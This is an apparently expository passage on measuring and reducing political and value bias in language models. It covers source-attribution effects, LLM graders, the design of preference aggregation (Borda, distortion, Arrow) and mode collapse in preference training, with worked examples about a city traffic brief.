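Agreeing with the user is also different from deferring to a source that the user quotes. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives wordings that separate the two. In one, a note attributes a wrong answer to a verified expert source. In another, the user claims to be the expert and gives the same wrong answer. The paper argues that the two kinds of deference are not interchangeable, so a model that resists an insistent user may still defer to a source that looks authoritative. Because the paper's questions have correct answers, errors are easy to count, but for a question of values the tester can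 only measure how far the answer moves.

### Changing the source

In the second example from AlgorithmWatch, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear energy from 0 to 1. The same argument scored 0.78 under the letterhead of the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research institute, and 0.58 under that of the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's explanation was that the foundation opposes nuclear power, so it was implausible that the foundation would make this argument.

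Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, gives the whole sequence, which comes from a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Source named, in order | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| "Policy researchers" | 0.72 |
| Balthasar Glättli, a Green politician | 0.65 |
| Swiss Energy Foundation | 0.58 |
| Karin Keller-Sutter, a Liberal minister | 0.70 |
| Avenir Suisse, a think tank | 0.75 |
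| KOF Swiss Economic Institute | 0.78 |

The seven ratings are not independent, because the model could see its earlier ones. It may have raised the last score partly to contrast with the fourth. In another conversation, which used German sources and an argument that began with the same words, the same model gave 0.75 every time, including for a Green politician.

The 26 conversations in this exploratory audit vary in the same way. In eight of them, all seven ratings were identical. The largest range was 0.43, for an argument about AI and security that Sonnet 4 rated 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, and 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity office. GPT-4o's ratings never varied by more than 0.12 within a conversation. In October 2026 Loi corrected an earlier version of the paper, which had wrongly said that the model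 started afresh for each source. Loi also withdrew several conclusions, including an estimate that one political side suffered more than the other.

A later study by Loi, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, fixes the main flaw. Its design was registered in advance, and each rating came from a separate request. It collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator, with pairs of sources and pairs of opposing texts. These are the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about American AI policy:

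| Argument | Under CODEPINK, a peace group | Under College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The difference changes by 0.301 between the two rows, so the effect of the name depends on the text it is attached to. If the model simply rated text higher whenever it carried one group's name, the difference would be about the same in both rows. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 also showed changes above 0.05 on some German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator stayed below 0.05 on every pair. The study has no version without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the first rating or the Republicans' name raised it.

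Loi thinks models may sometimes consider the source. When a reader can't check a claim, it matters who makes it, and an organisation that argues against its own interests may deserve more trust. Sonnet 4 reasoned this way in one conversation from the audit. It raised its score for an argument for looser debt rules from 0.65 to 0.75 when the supposed author was Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. In the nuclear case, it treated a similarly unexpected source as a reason for doubt.

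An official can't correct for a habit that works in both directions, but she can ask three separate questions: whether the source is likely to have said this, how reliable the source is, and how good the argument is with the name removed. If the traders' association writes in favour of a congestion charge, the answer to the first question may well be "unlikely", but that shouldn't lower the rating of the argument.

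### Models as judges

Nearly all of these tests use a model to read the answers, because 636,000 are too many for people to read. The grader is then a source of error, and the same kinds of bias can affect it.

Röttger and colleagues checked their grader, Llama 3.1 70B, unusually well. Two people classified 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. Against their labels, the model scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that weights each class equally. It scored 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same stance, and it almost never mistook a positive text for a negative one. A second check on 900 of the final responses gave 0.78. A grader this accurate can find a strong slant on an issue, but it is much less reliable for telling a one-sided text from one with a brief caveat.

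Judging values seems to be harder. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models score how strongly texts supported or opposed a given value, from −10 to 10. For 48 per cent of the texts, the models disagreed on the direction (whether the score should be positive or negative). Rewording the instructions changed a score by 3.6 points on average. When the models instead ranked texts against each other, disagreement on direction fell to 29 per cent and the average effect of rewording fell to 2.3 points. Agreement with existing human labels on direction rose from 82.5 to 86.8 per cent.

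The rankings can be turned back into scores. Give each text a strength, *a* for the first and *b* for the second. In the model that Kim and colleagues use, the chance that a grader ranks the first one higher is

P(first above second) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If graders rate brief A as putting more weight on equality than brief B in 75 of 100 comparisons, then *a* − *b* = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Repeating this for many pairs places all the briefs on one scale. A ministry could include a few briefs that its own staff have already judged, as reference points. Ranking is clearly the better choice, but graders still disagree about direction on 29 per cent of texts, so their judgement of any single brief shouldn't be final.

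Using several graders helps with random mistakes but not with shared ones. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), a study of reports that AI systems research on their own, used graders from three model families and warns that agreement among them does not show that they are accurate. The monoculture problem applies here too, because graders that learned from similar text may all label a congestion charge as the moderate option.

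The same study reports a flaw in its scoring that is easy to repeat by accident: one of its scores is zero both for a text that supports both sides and for a text that supports neither. *IssueBench* similarly combines neutral and ambivalent responses in its middle class. The difference matters a lot in brainstorming, because an answer that argues for both buses and a congestion charge is useful, while one that says congestion is a complex issue is not.

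Even a fairly accurate grader distorts the totals. Suppose that it catches 90 per cent of slanted answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of balanced ones. If 20 per cent of an assistant's answers are slanted, the grader reports

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

After an update, the share of slanted answers falls by three-quarters, to 5 per cent, but the grader's reported figure falls by less than half, to 0.14. Checking a sample by hand reveals the grader's two error rates, which the tester can use to correct the reported figure. If the grader wrongly flags arguments for new roads more often than arguments for buses, the tester needs a separate correction for each.

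The grader should also not know where a text came from. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by Germani and Spitale, compares models' ratings of statements with and without a named author, including cases where the named author is another model. In one example that Loi describes, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero when the supposed author was "a person from China". A grader that sees "answer by Claude" at the top of a page could be affected similarly, and removing the line has no downside.

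### The language of the prompt

*IssueBench* is in English, but many ministries work in other languages. Results may not transfer even between two written forms of the same language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model's answers in simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, with those in traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan. In one comparison, the simplified-character answer described American military spending as a fiscal black hole and accused the country of imperial overstretch. The traditional-character answer discussed alliances, United Nations authorisation, and costs and benefits, and avoided moral verdicts. This example is hand-picked and comes from a single model from early 2025, but an official who writes in only one script would see only one of these answers.

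Lim and Röttger's *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* separates the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of a model's origin by giving American and Chinese models the same requests in English and Chinese, on 60 issues taken from both countries' news. The *IssueBench* results already suggest that origin matters by itself, because Qwen and DeepSeek differed from the other models on Chinese politics even though every prompt was in English.

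In a country with several official languages, the assistant should get the traffic request in each one. Bilingual officials need to check the translations first, because if one version uses a word for "charge" that is closer to "tax", the test will measure the translator's choice of word. The grader also needs checking in each language, since an accuracy of 0.77 in English may not hold in Estonian.

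### A test set for one ministry

A transport ministry doesn't need two million prompts. Röttger and colleagues found that a smaller set of templates than the 1,000 they used would have made no meaningful difference to the results for each issue. About 100 answers are enough to estimate a percentage to within 10 points:

n ≈ 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 96

It is better to send 100 differently worded requests once than to send one request 100 times, because officials don't all use the same wording. The wording should come from requests that staff have really made, with names and confidential details removed. The set might then look like this:

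| Kind of request | What the tester varies | What the grader records |
|---|---|---|
| "What could we do about congestion?" | Wording and language | Which of the five positions appear, and which comes first |
| "Write a page on congestion charging" | Wording | Stance, with "both sides" and "neither" kept apart |
| "Make the best case for..." | Each of the five positions in turn | Which of two cases is stronger, without knowing which the ministry prefers |
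| "What does the evidence support?" | The reader's office and stated concern, in all combinations | Whether the verdict changes |
| "How strong is this argument?" | The named source, in a new conversation each time | How far the rating moves, compared with no source |
| "Summarise this consultation response" | Who wrote it | Whether the writer's main concern survives |

The last row is there because a summary can change a text's values without inventing any option. In tests from 2021, Johnson and colleagues found that an early GPT-3 summarized Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a text about controlling immigration. It preserved the values in United Nations documents better. These cases are a reason to run the test, but they don't predict how current models will do, because those models have had far more training.

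People with a stake in the policy should help write the answer key. The traders' association can say what a fair sentence about access for shops would contain, and the motorists' club can do the same for roads. The ministry should keep some requests secret, especially if it makes neutrality a condition of its contracts, because a supplier could tune the assistant to the published ones. It should also save every answer with the date and model version. When the supplier updates the model, the ministry can send the same requests again, and its staff can read the first 20 pairs of old and new answers before they look at any score.

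## Collecting and combining people's values

A ministry that asks the traders' association what a fair sentence about local shops would contain is collecting values on a small scale. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users has the same task on a much larger scale. Both must decide whom to ask, what to ask for, and how to turn conflicting replies into something a model can use.

### Whom to ask

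Who is asked can change the result even if everyone answers honestly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, many of them controversial, and rated up to four models' replies to each opening message.

The researchers then simulated letting a small panel of Americans pick one model for everybody. In each run, the panel chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other Americans. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to make a poor choice. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even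 the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when shown beside three others.

A representative sample can still contain too few members of a small group. If shopkeepers make up 8 per cent of a city, a panel of ten residents has a 43 per cent chance of including none (0.92¹⁰). A sample of 1,000 would include about 80, but a percentage based on 80 people can be off by 11 points in either direction. A city that wants to know what shopkeepers think has to recruit extra shopkeepers, then give each one less weight when it estimates the opinion of all residents.

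### Ratings, principles and reasons

Most preference datasets record only which of two answers a person preferred. Kirk and colleagues instead had people rate answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stored its position as a number from 1 to 100. Researchers can turn such ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. However, one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

The same participants also said in a survey which qualities they wanted in a model, but these statements were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. The design of the task may explain some of this gap. Still, the gap suggests that a developer can reach different conclusions about what people want by asking them for principles than by asking them to judge answers.

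Principles are easier for outsiders to read and dispute. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not implement, 275 statements remained.

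Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. If 86 per cent of each group agree with a statement, its consensus is 0.74. If 99 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B agree with a second statement, its consensus is 0.59. Both statements have the support of 86 per cent of participants, but only the first passes the researchers' cut-off of about 0.72.

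*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the larger group can't impose a statement that the smaller one rejects. But the formula protects only the groups the software finds, so a few dozen shopkeepers scattered across both groups would get no protection. It also selects rules that hardly anyone disputes. A rule that the assistant should be honest would probably pass, but one putting equality before efficiency probably wouldn't, so the official's traffic question would remain open.

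Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

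A short rule often leaves out why its author wanted it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord and colleagues try to record those reasons. They put each participant's values on "values cards" and ask participants which of two cards is wiser in a given context. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link connects a value to one judged wiser in a particular context. In advice about traffic, for instance, people might judge "help those who have no other way to get to work" wiser than "get everyone to work faster".

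Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said the process had clarified what mattered to them. This is good evidence that people recognise their values in the cards, but it doesn't guarantee that a commuter and a shopkeeper will agree on which value is wiser. If they disagree, somebody has to decide how many judgements are enough to establish a link.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five requests and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

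OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, adopted some of the proposals, and postponed or rejected others. The 80 per cent figure is rough because the reasoning model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the document. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for future research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

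### Answers that are too alike

People can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta tested whether models normally offer enough choice. They surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. These answers contrasted traditional values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression.

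People within each country differed widely in what they chose. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all of their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Developers usually collect comparisons by generating several answers independently and asking people to choose one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an average of only 15 per cent of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. A religious person who asks for help after a bereavement might therefore have to choose among four secular answers. The data would record which wording she preferred, but not that she wanted an answer that mentioned her faith. Similarly, if a shopkeeper objects to all four charging schemes she is shown, her choice reveals only which one she minds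 least.

To solve this, the researchers asked a single model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures from 15 to 60 per cent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 per cent for security. Varied answers from one model were also more useful for training than ordinary answers from 21 models. Models trained on the varied answers to favour a particular value beat their original versions about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time, no better than chance, for models trained on ordinary answers.

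GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in that training experiment and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human raters. Even with the new prompt, 40 per cent of the sets contained no traditional answer, and a model can't offer a position that it doesn't associate with "diverse values". For the traffic brief, it would be safer to list the five positions and request an answer for each.

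Meta used the new method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how much people disagree about them. In earlier datasets such as PRISM, usually only one person judged the answers to each request.

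All five exercises left people out:

| Exercise | What people gave | What it changed | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Ratings from 1 to 100, and a survey | No model; it produced a public dataset | People who don't speak English; the sample was also disproportionately white, Western and educated |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Huang and colleagues) | Written rules and votes | A test model | Anyone outside the US, and Americans unfamiliar with generative AI; the sample was not matched by race |
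| Moral graph (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*) | Values and judgements of which is wiser | No released model; it is a proposed target for training | People who don't use the system, unless the organisers invite them |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Choices among four answers, with reasons for 44 per cent | Test versions of two models; the main product is a public dataset | People outside five countries; the balanced samples matched age, gender and ethnicity, but not education |
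| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | Rankings with reasons | Parts of the Model Spec | People who can't read English; about a third of participants lived in the US |

Some of these gaps had practical causes. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. But those people are still affected by the decisions of officials who use chatbots.

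### From comparisons to a ranking

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula for pairs as Kim and colleagues' ranking of texts. Each answer has a score *u*, and the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))). The developer chooses the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Because each answer gets only one score, the model treats all the comparisons as if they came from a single, slightly inconsistent person.

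In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the comparisons come from people who disagree, the scores learned from them rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common.

Suppose that a city has three options. Sixty per cent of residents rank charging first, public transport second and no charge third, and the other 40 per cent have the reverse order. If everyone always chooses the option they rank higher, the win rates are:

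| Option | Against charging | Against public transport | Against no charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Public transport | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No charge | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

Charging ranks first, with a best-fitting Bradley–Terry score of about 0.27, compared with 0 for public transport and −0.27 for no charge. These scores correspond to a person who would choose charging over no charge 63 per cent of the time. But the city consists of two groups with firm and opposite views, so nobody in it is that undecided.

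Now suppose that each resident's satisfaction is 1 with their first choice, 0.7 with public transport and 0 with their last choice:

| Option | The 60 per cent | The 40 per cent | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Public transport | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No charge | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Public transport is the best option both on average and for the worst-off group, but it came second in the comparisons. The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a better formula wouldn't solve this. In a second city where public transport gave everyone a satisfaction of only 0.3, residents would rank the options in the same order and make the same choices, but charging would have the highest average. A rule that uses only these comparisons must give both cities the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues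 prove a general version of this result.

Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a minor annoyance but deprives a minority of information they need to afford college.

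Pooling is sometimes harmless. If people's views differ in much the same way for every option, the Borda count ranks the options in the same order as average satisfaction. However, taking intensity into account could let a small group with extreme preferences determine the result.

People can also gain by misstating their preferences under the Borda count. The 40 per cent could pretend to rank public transport first, no charge second and charging last. Public transport's average win rate would then rise to 0.7, beating charging's 0.6. The lie produces the better outcome here, but the 60 per cent could respond by pretending to rank public transport last, and charging would win again. Ratings are no safer, because people can exaggerate their preferences by moving a slider to the end.

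### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much satisfaction a training method can lose in this way. The measure comes from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction actually achieved

In the city with three options, the distortion is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. A method's overall distortion is the highest it can reach in any possible population, so it limits how badly the method can do but doesn't predict how well it will usually do.

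Gölz and colleagues assume that people sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when they barely care which one they get. They model each person's choices separately with the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying the difference in satisfaction between the two options by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the option they prefer.

These mistakes help the Borda count pick the right option, public transport. With β = 2, a resident in the majority prefers charging to public transport by 0.3 and chooses charging 65 per cent of the time. A resident in the minority prefers public transport by 0.7 and chooses it 80 per cent of the time. Across the city, public transport wins 53 per cent of these comparisons, and it also beats no charge, so the Borda count picks it. As β grows, people make fewer mistakes and the Borda count goes back to picking charging.

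But mistakes reveal intensity only imperfectly. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.3 when β = 2 and 2.5 when β = 5. At β = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average. The proof uses a small minority who care intensely about one option and a large majority who slightly prefer anything else. The groups can be sized so that every comparison is a tie, and then no amount of data reveals which option the minority needs. Shopkeepers who depend on access by car could be such a minority.

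RLHF can do much worse than this limit because in practice developers keep the trained model close to its starting point. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer the model would almost never give. The scores then fit those comparisons well but may be wrong for the answers the model does give, so the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The researchers did not determine how large the distortion gets if raters compare answers the model normally gives.

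An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit exactly. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in a vote. Its guarantee is better, but it can't restore missing information. In the city where everyone always chooses their favourite, charging beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, so Nash learning also picks charging.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) uses information about who the users are to extend the guarantee to several groups at once, even when people belong to more than one. The method can give different groups different answers, and it compares each group's result with the best single mix of answers for that group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and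 1.28 with Nash learning.

This could work well for coffee, or for a chatbot that advises people about their own lives. It would help less with the traffic brief, because an official reads the answer, while the shopkeepers affected by the result may never use the assistant. Tailoring the brief to the official's own group would make the problem worse.

### The worst-off group

A maximin rule chooses the option under which the worst-off group does best. In the sixty–forty example, it chooses public transport because that gives both groups 0.7, while every other option gives one group 0.

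In other cases, maximin can impose large losses on most people for a small gain to the worst-off. Suppose one plan gives 99 per cent of residents a satisfaction of 0.9 and the remaining 1 per cent 0.5, while another gives everybody 0.51. Maximin selects the second plan, although nearly everyone is much worse off under it. The result also depends on how the population is divided into groups. If shopkeepers count as a separate group, their losses can determine which plan is chosen, but if they are included in "city-centre residents", the group's average may hide those losses.

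Maximin also needs satisfaction scores that mean the same thing across groups, and preference comparisons don't provide them. A developer could ask for ratings, but would have to assume that a commuter's 70 and a shopkeeper's 70 mean roughly the same. The group-aware consensus of Huang and colleagues is a milder alternative. It multiplies the shares of people who agree in each group, so it doesn't need satisfaction scores, and high support in one group can't easily offset low support in another.

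### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for any combination of individual rankings
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking
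- the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person's ranking always decides the result

The Borda count violates the third condition. Suppose that the 40 per cent sincerely rank public transport first, "no charge" second and charging last. With all three options, public transport beats charging by 0.7 to 0.6. If the ministry drops "no charge" from the list, charging beats public transport by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about either option and "no charge" could not have won. Choosing which answers to show raters can therefore decide the winner, as well as hide what some people want.

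Arrow's theorem shows that every rule based on rankings has to give up some desirable property, but it doesn't show that fair collective decisions are impossible. A developer may reasonably accept a Borda count's sensitivity to the list of options if somebody chooses the list carefully and publishes it. The theorem doesn't apply to ratings because they contain more information than rankings, but using them brings back the problem of comparing one person's 70 with another's. Either way, choosing a rule is a value judgement, even when a developer does it by pooling comparisons without thinking about the choice.

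### When a brainstorm needs a winner

The official with the traffic brief asked for options, so the assistant doesn't have to settle the residents' disagreement over charging. It can present all three options and report that 60 per cent of residents put charging first, 40 per cent put no charge first, and public transport is everyone's second choice. If a survey has also found that both groups consider public transport acceptable, the brief can say so. The minister learns much more from this than from a brief that gives only the majority's first choice.

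Pooling is still useful when a system has to choose a single action, as Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge. A chatbot's developer needs a way to choose the rules that must apply to everyone, such as when to refuse a request. A long consultation may also produce more proposals than anyone will read, so somebody has to decide which ones to present in detail.

Choosing several options is a different problem from choosing the best one. If the brief has space for only two, the Borda count selects charging and public transport, which leaves out the first choice of 40 per cent of the city. Selecting charging and no charge would include everyone's first choice but omit public transport, the compromise. For a brainstorm, it is probably better to include all three, with a shorter paragraph for each. The minister must still decide whether to charge drivers, and will have to defend that decision to the people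 who lose by it.

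## Training a model to keep several positions

A brief can present charging, public transport and no charge only if the model still produces all three. Ordinary preference training works against this, because it rewards each answer for how much raters like it, regardless of whether the model still produces others.

The developer usually looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × KL

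KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. (This β is one divided by the β in the earlier formula for the odds between two answers.) *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the slope of this expression to zero for every answer while keeping the total probability at 1:

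new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a model that starts with a fairly even spread of answers:

| | Reward | Original share | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 1 | 40% | 57% | 99.4% |
| Public transport | 0.5 | 35% | 30% | 0.6% |
| No charge | 0 | 25% | 13% | 0.003% |
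| Chance that ten separate answers include "no charge" | | 94% | 75% | 0.03% |

Always recommending charging would raise the average reward from 0.575 to 1, a gain of about 0.43, and would move the model by a KL of 0.92. At β = 1, the penalty for that move is 0.92, which is larger than the gain. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.09, so the model ends up recommending charging almost every time.

Answers that raters like equally should keep their original odds. But raters also seem to prefer text that sounds familiar, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias and treats as a separate cause of narrowing. Suppose raters think all three options are equally good but add a small bonus for familiarity, equal to half the logarithm of the answer's original probability. The bonus puts charging ahead of no charge by only 0.24, about a quarter of the gap in the table, but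 at β = 0.1 the shares still become 66, 30 and 4 per cent.

Training may also miss the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which an answer is either valid or invalid. If the model can't exactly match the ideal spread of valid answers, a small β favours whichever version of the model gives the fewest invalid answers, however narrow its range. A model can easily avoid invalid answers by repeating one valid answer. This is a qualitative prediction from theory, but it would explain why models drop answers that nobody disliked.

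### How much models narrow in practice

Researchers call the extreme case mode collapse. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned versions that developers release as assistants, using 22 tasks that have many valid answers. Over 70 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' answers were valid, but in 100 attempts without examples to follow, Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six different valid answers per task, and Llama about 24. The pretrained models repeated themselves much less, but without examples, fewer than 20 per cent of their answers were valid.

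That comparison covers everything developers do after pretraining, but a study by Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), separates the stages. Supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to a question meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so for many of its questions a single meaning is desirable.

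A task with no best answer gives clearer evidence. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks for an even spread over several options, more than 94 per cent of calls return the same one. On some requests, the gap between options exceeded 14 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising a model's temperature, a setting normally about 1, flattens its probabilities, but even a temperature of 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

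Jang and colleagues found in *Sample What You Say* (2026) that this kind of collapse grows with every stage of training after pretraining. That seems to contradict Liu's result for supervised fine-tuning, but both findings could be right, because one test concerns an even draw and the other concerns the meaning of factual answers. Neither test concerns policy. Bhatia and colleagues found that popular preference data changed models' average stances only slightly, but a model's answers can become more alike while its average stance stays the same.

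*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested how well language models predict people's survey answers. The models' predictions had 67 to 85 per cent of the variance of people's actual answers. The figure was 72 per cent for a random forest, a standard statistical method with no language model or preference training. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come from predicting people's answers with limited information. The predictions kept nearly the full spread of people's answers on partisan questions but lost most of it on questions of personal judgement.

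The same study compared ordinary models with versions altered to remove their safety training. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma 3, and hardly changed for Qwen3.5. On a question about sovereignty, gpt-oss got worse without the safety training while Gemma 3 got better. The alteration doesn't restore the model that existed before preference training, but the results are a reason not to assume that alignment affects every model in the same way.

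Researchers also disagree about whether the remedy has to come from training. Jiang and colleagues concluded that it does, but Schaeffer and colleagues call that conclusion unsupported, partly because of their own results with more adventurous prompts. Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but each user has to ask for variety.

### Keeping more answers during preference training

The simplest change is to increase β, which keeps the trained model closer to the original. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows in theory that this preserves some of the original model's diversity but lowers accuracy in training. It works best when the original model is already capable.

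A large β can sharply reduce the number of problems a model solves, depending on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β on a model with half a billion parameters and compared them with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, the largest β (0.3) gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and both methods solved about 80 per cent of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same β cut the share of problems solved to 21 per cent, while replay reached 82 per cent. The rewards in these tests were for correct solutions, so the figures don't carry over to preferences about traffic policy.

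A large β also preserves the original model's flaws. If pretraining left a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning the local shops, a model held close to that starting point will still rarely mention them.

Another approach changes the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes collapse and that β only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that rare answers receive more reward and the model learns to give answers in proportion to their original rewards. In the traffic example, the model would suggest charging in two-thirds of its answers and public transport in one-third, and would never suggest having no charge.

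The zero in that example is arbitrary. Comparisons between answers show only differences in reward, so a developer could add 1 to every score without contradicting any rater. The three shares would then be 44, 33 and 22 per cent. The method therefore suits preferences less well than tasks where zero has a meaning, such as mathematics problems, where a wrong answer can score zero.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that stay closer to ordinary preference training. DivPO selects training examples to keep good but rare answers. A method by Chung and colleagues gives more weight to unusual answers, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead adds a marker to the prompt and trains the model to answer differently depending on the marker. With one marker for each of the five traffic positions, a ministry's software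 could request each position in turn, provided that the markers did come to represent those positions.

However, a reward for novelty goes to rare answers whether or not they are reasonable positions, so a fifth charging scheme with an odd name would also earn it.

### Training for coverage

Variety across many answers matters less when each answer already sets out several positions. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's original answers cover all five traffic positions and the other 95 per cent cover only one. If the reward is the share of positions covered, a complete answer gets a reward of 1 and a one-position answer gets 0.2. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the share of complete answers from 5 to 99.4 per cent. The pressure that eliminated "no charge" also removes almost all the one-sided answers. Overton pluralism is therefore compatible with ordinary preference training, as long as raters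 or graders reward answers for covering several positions.

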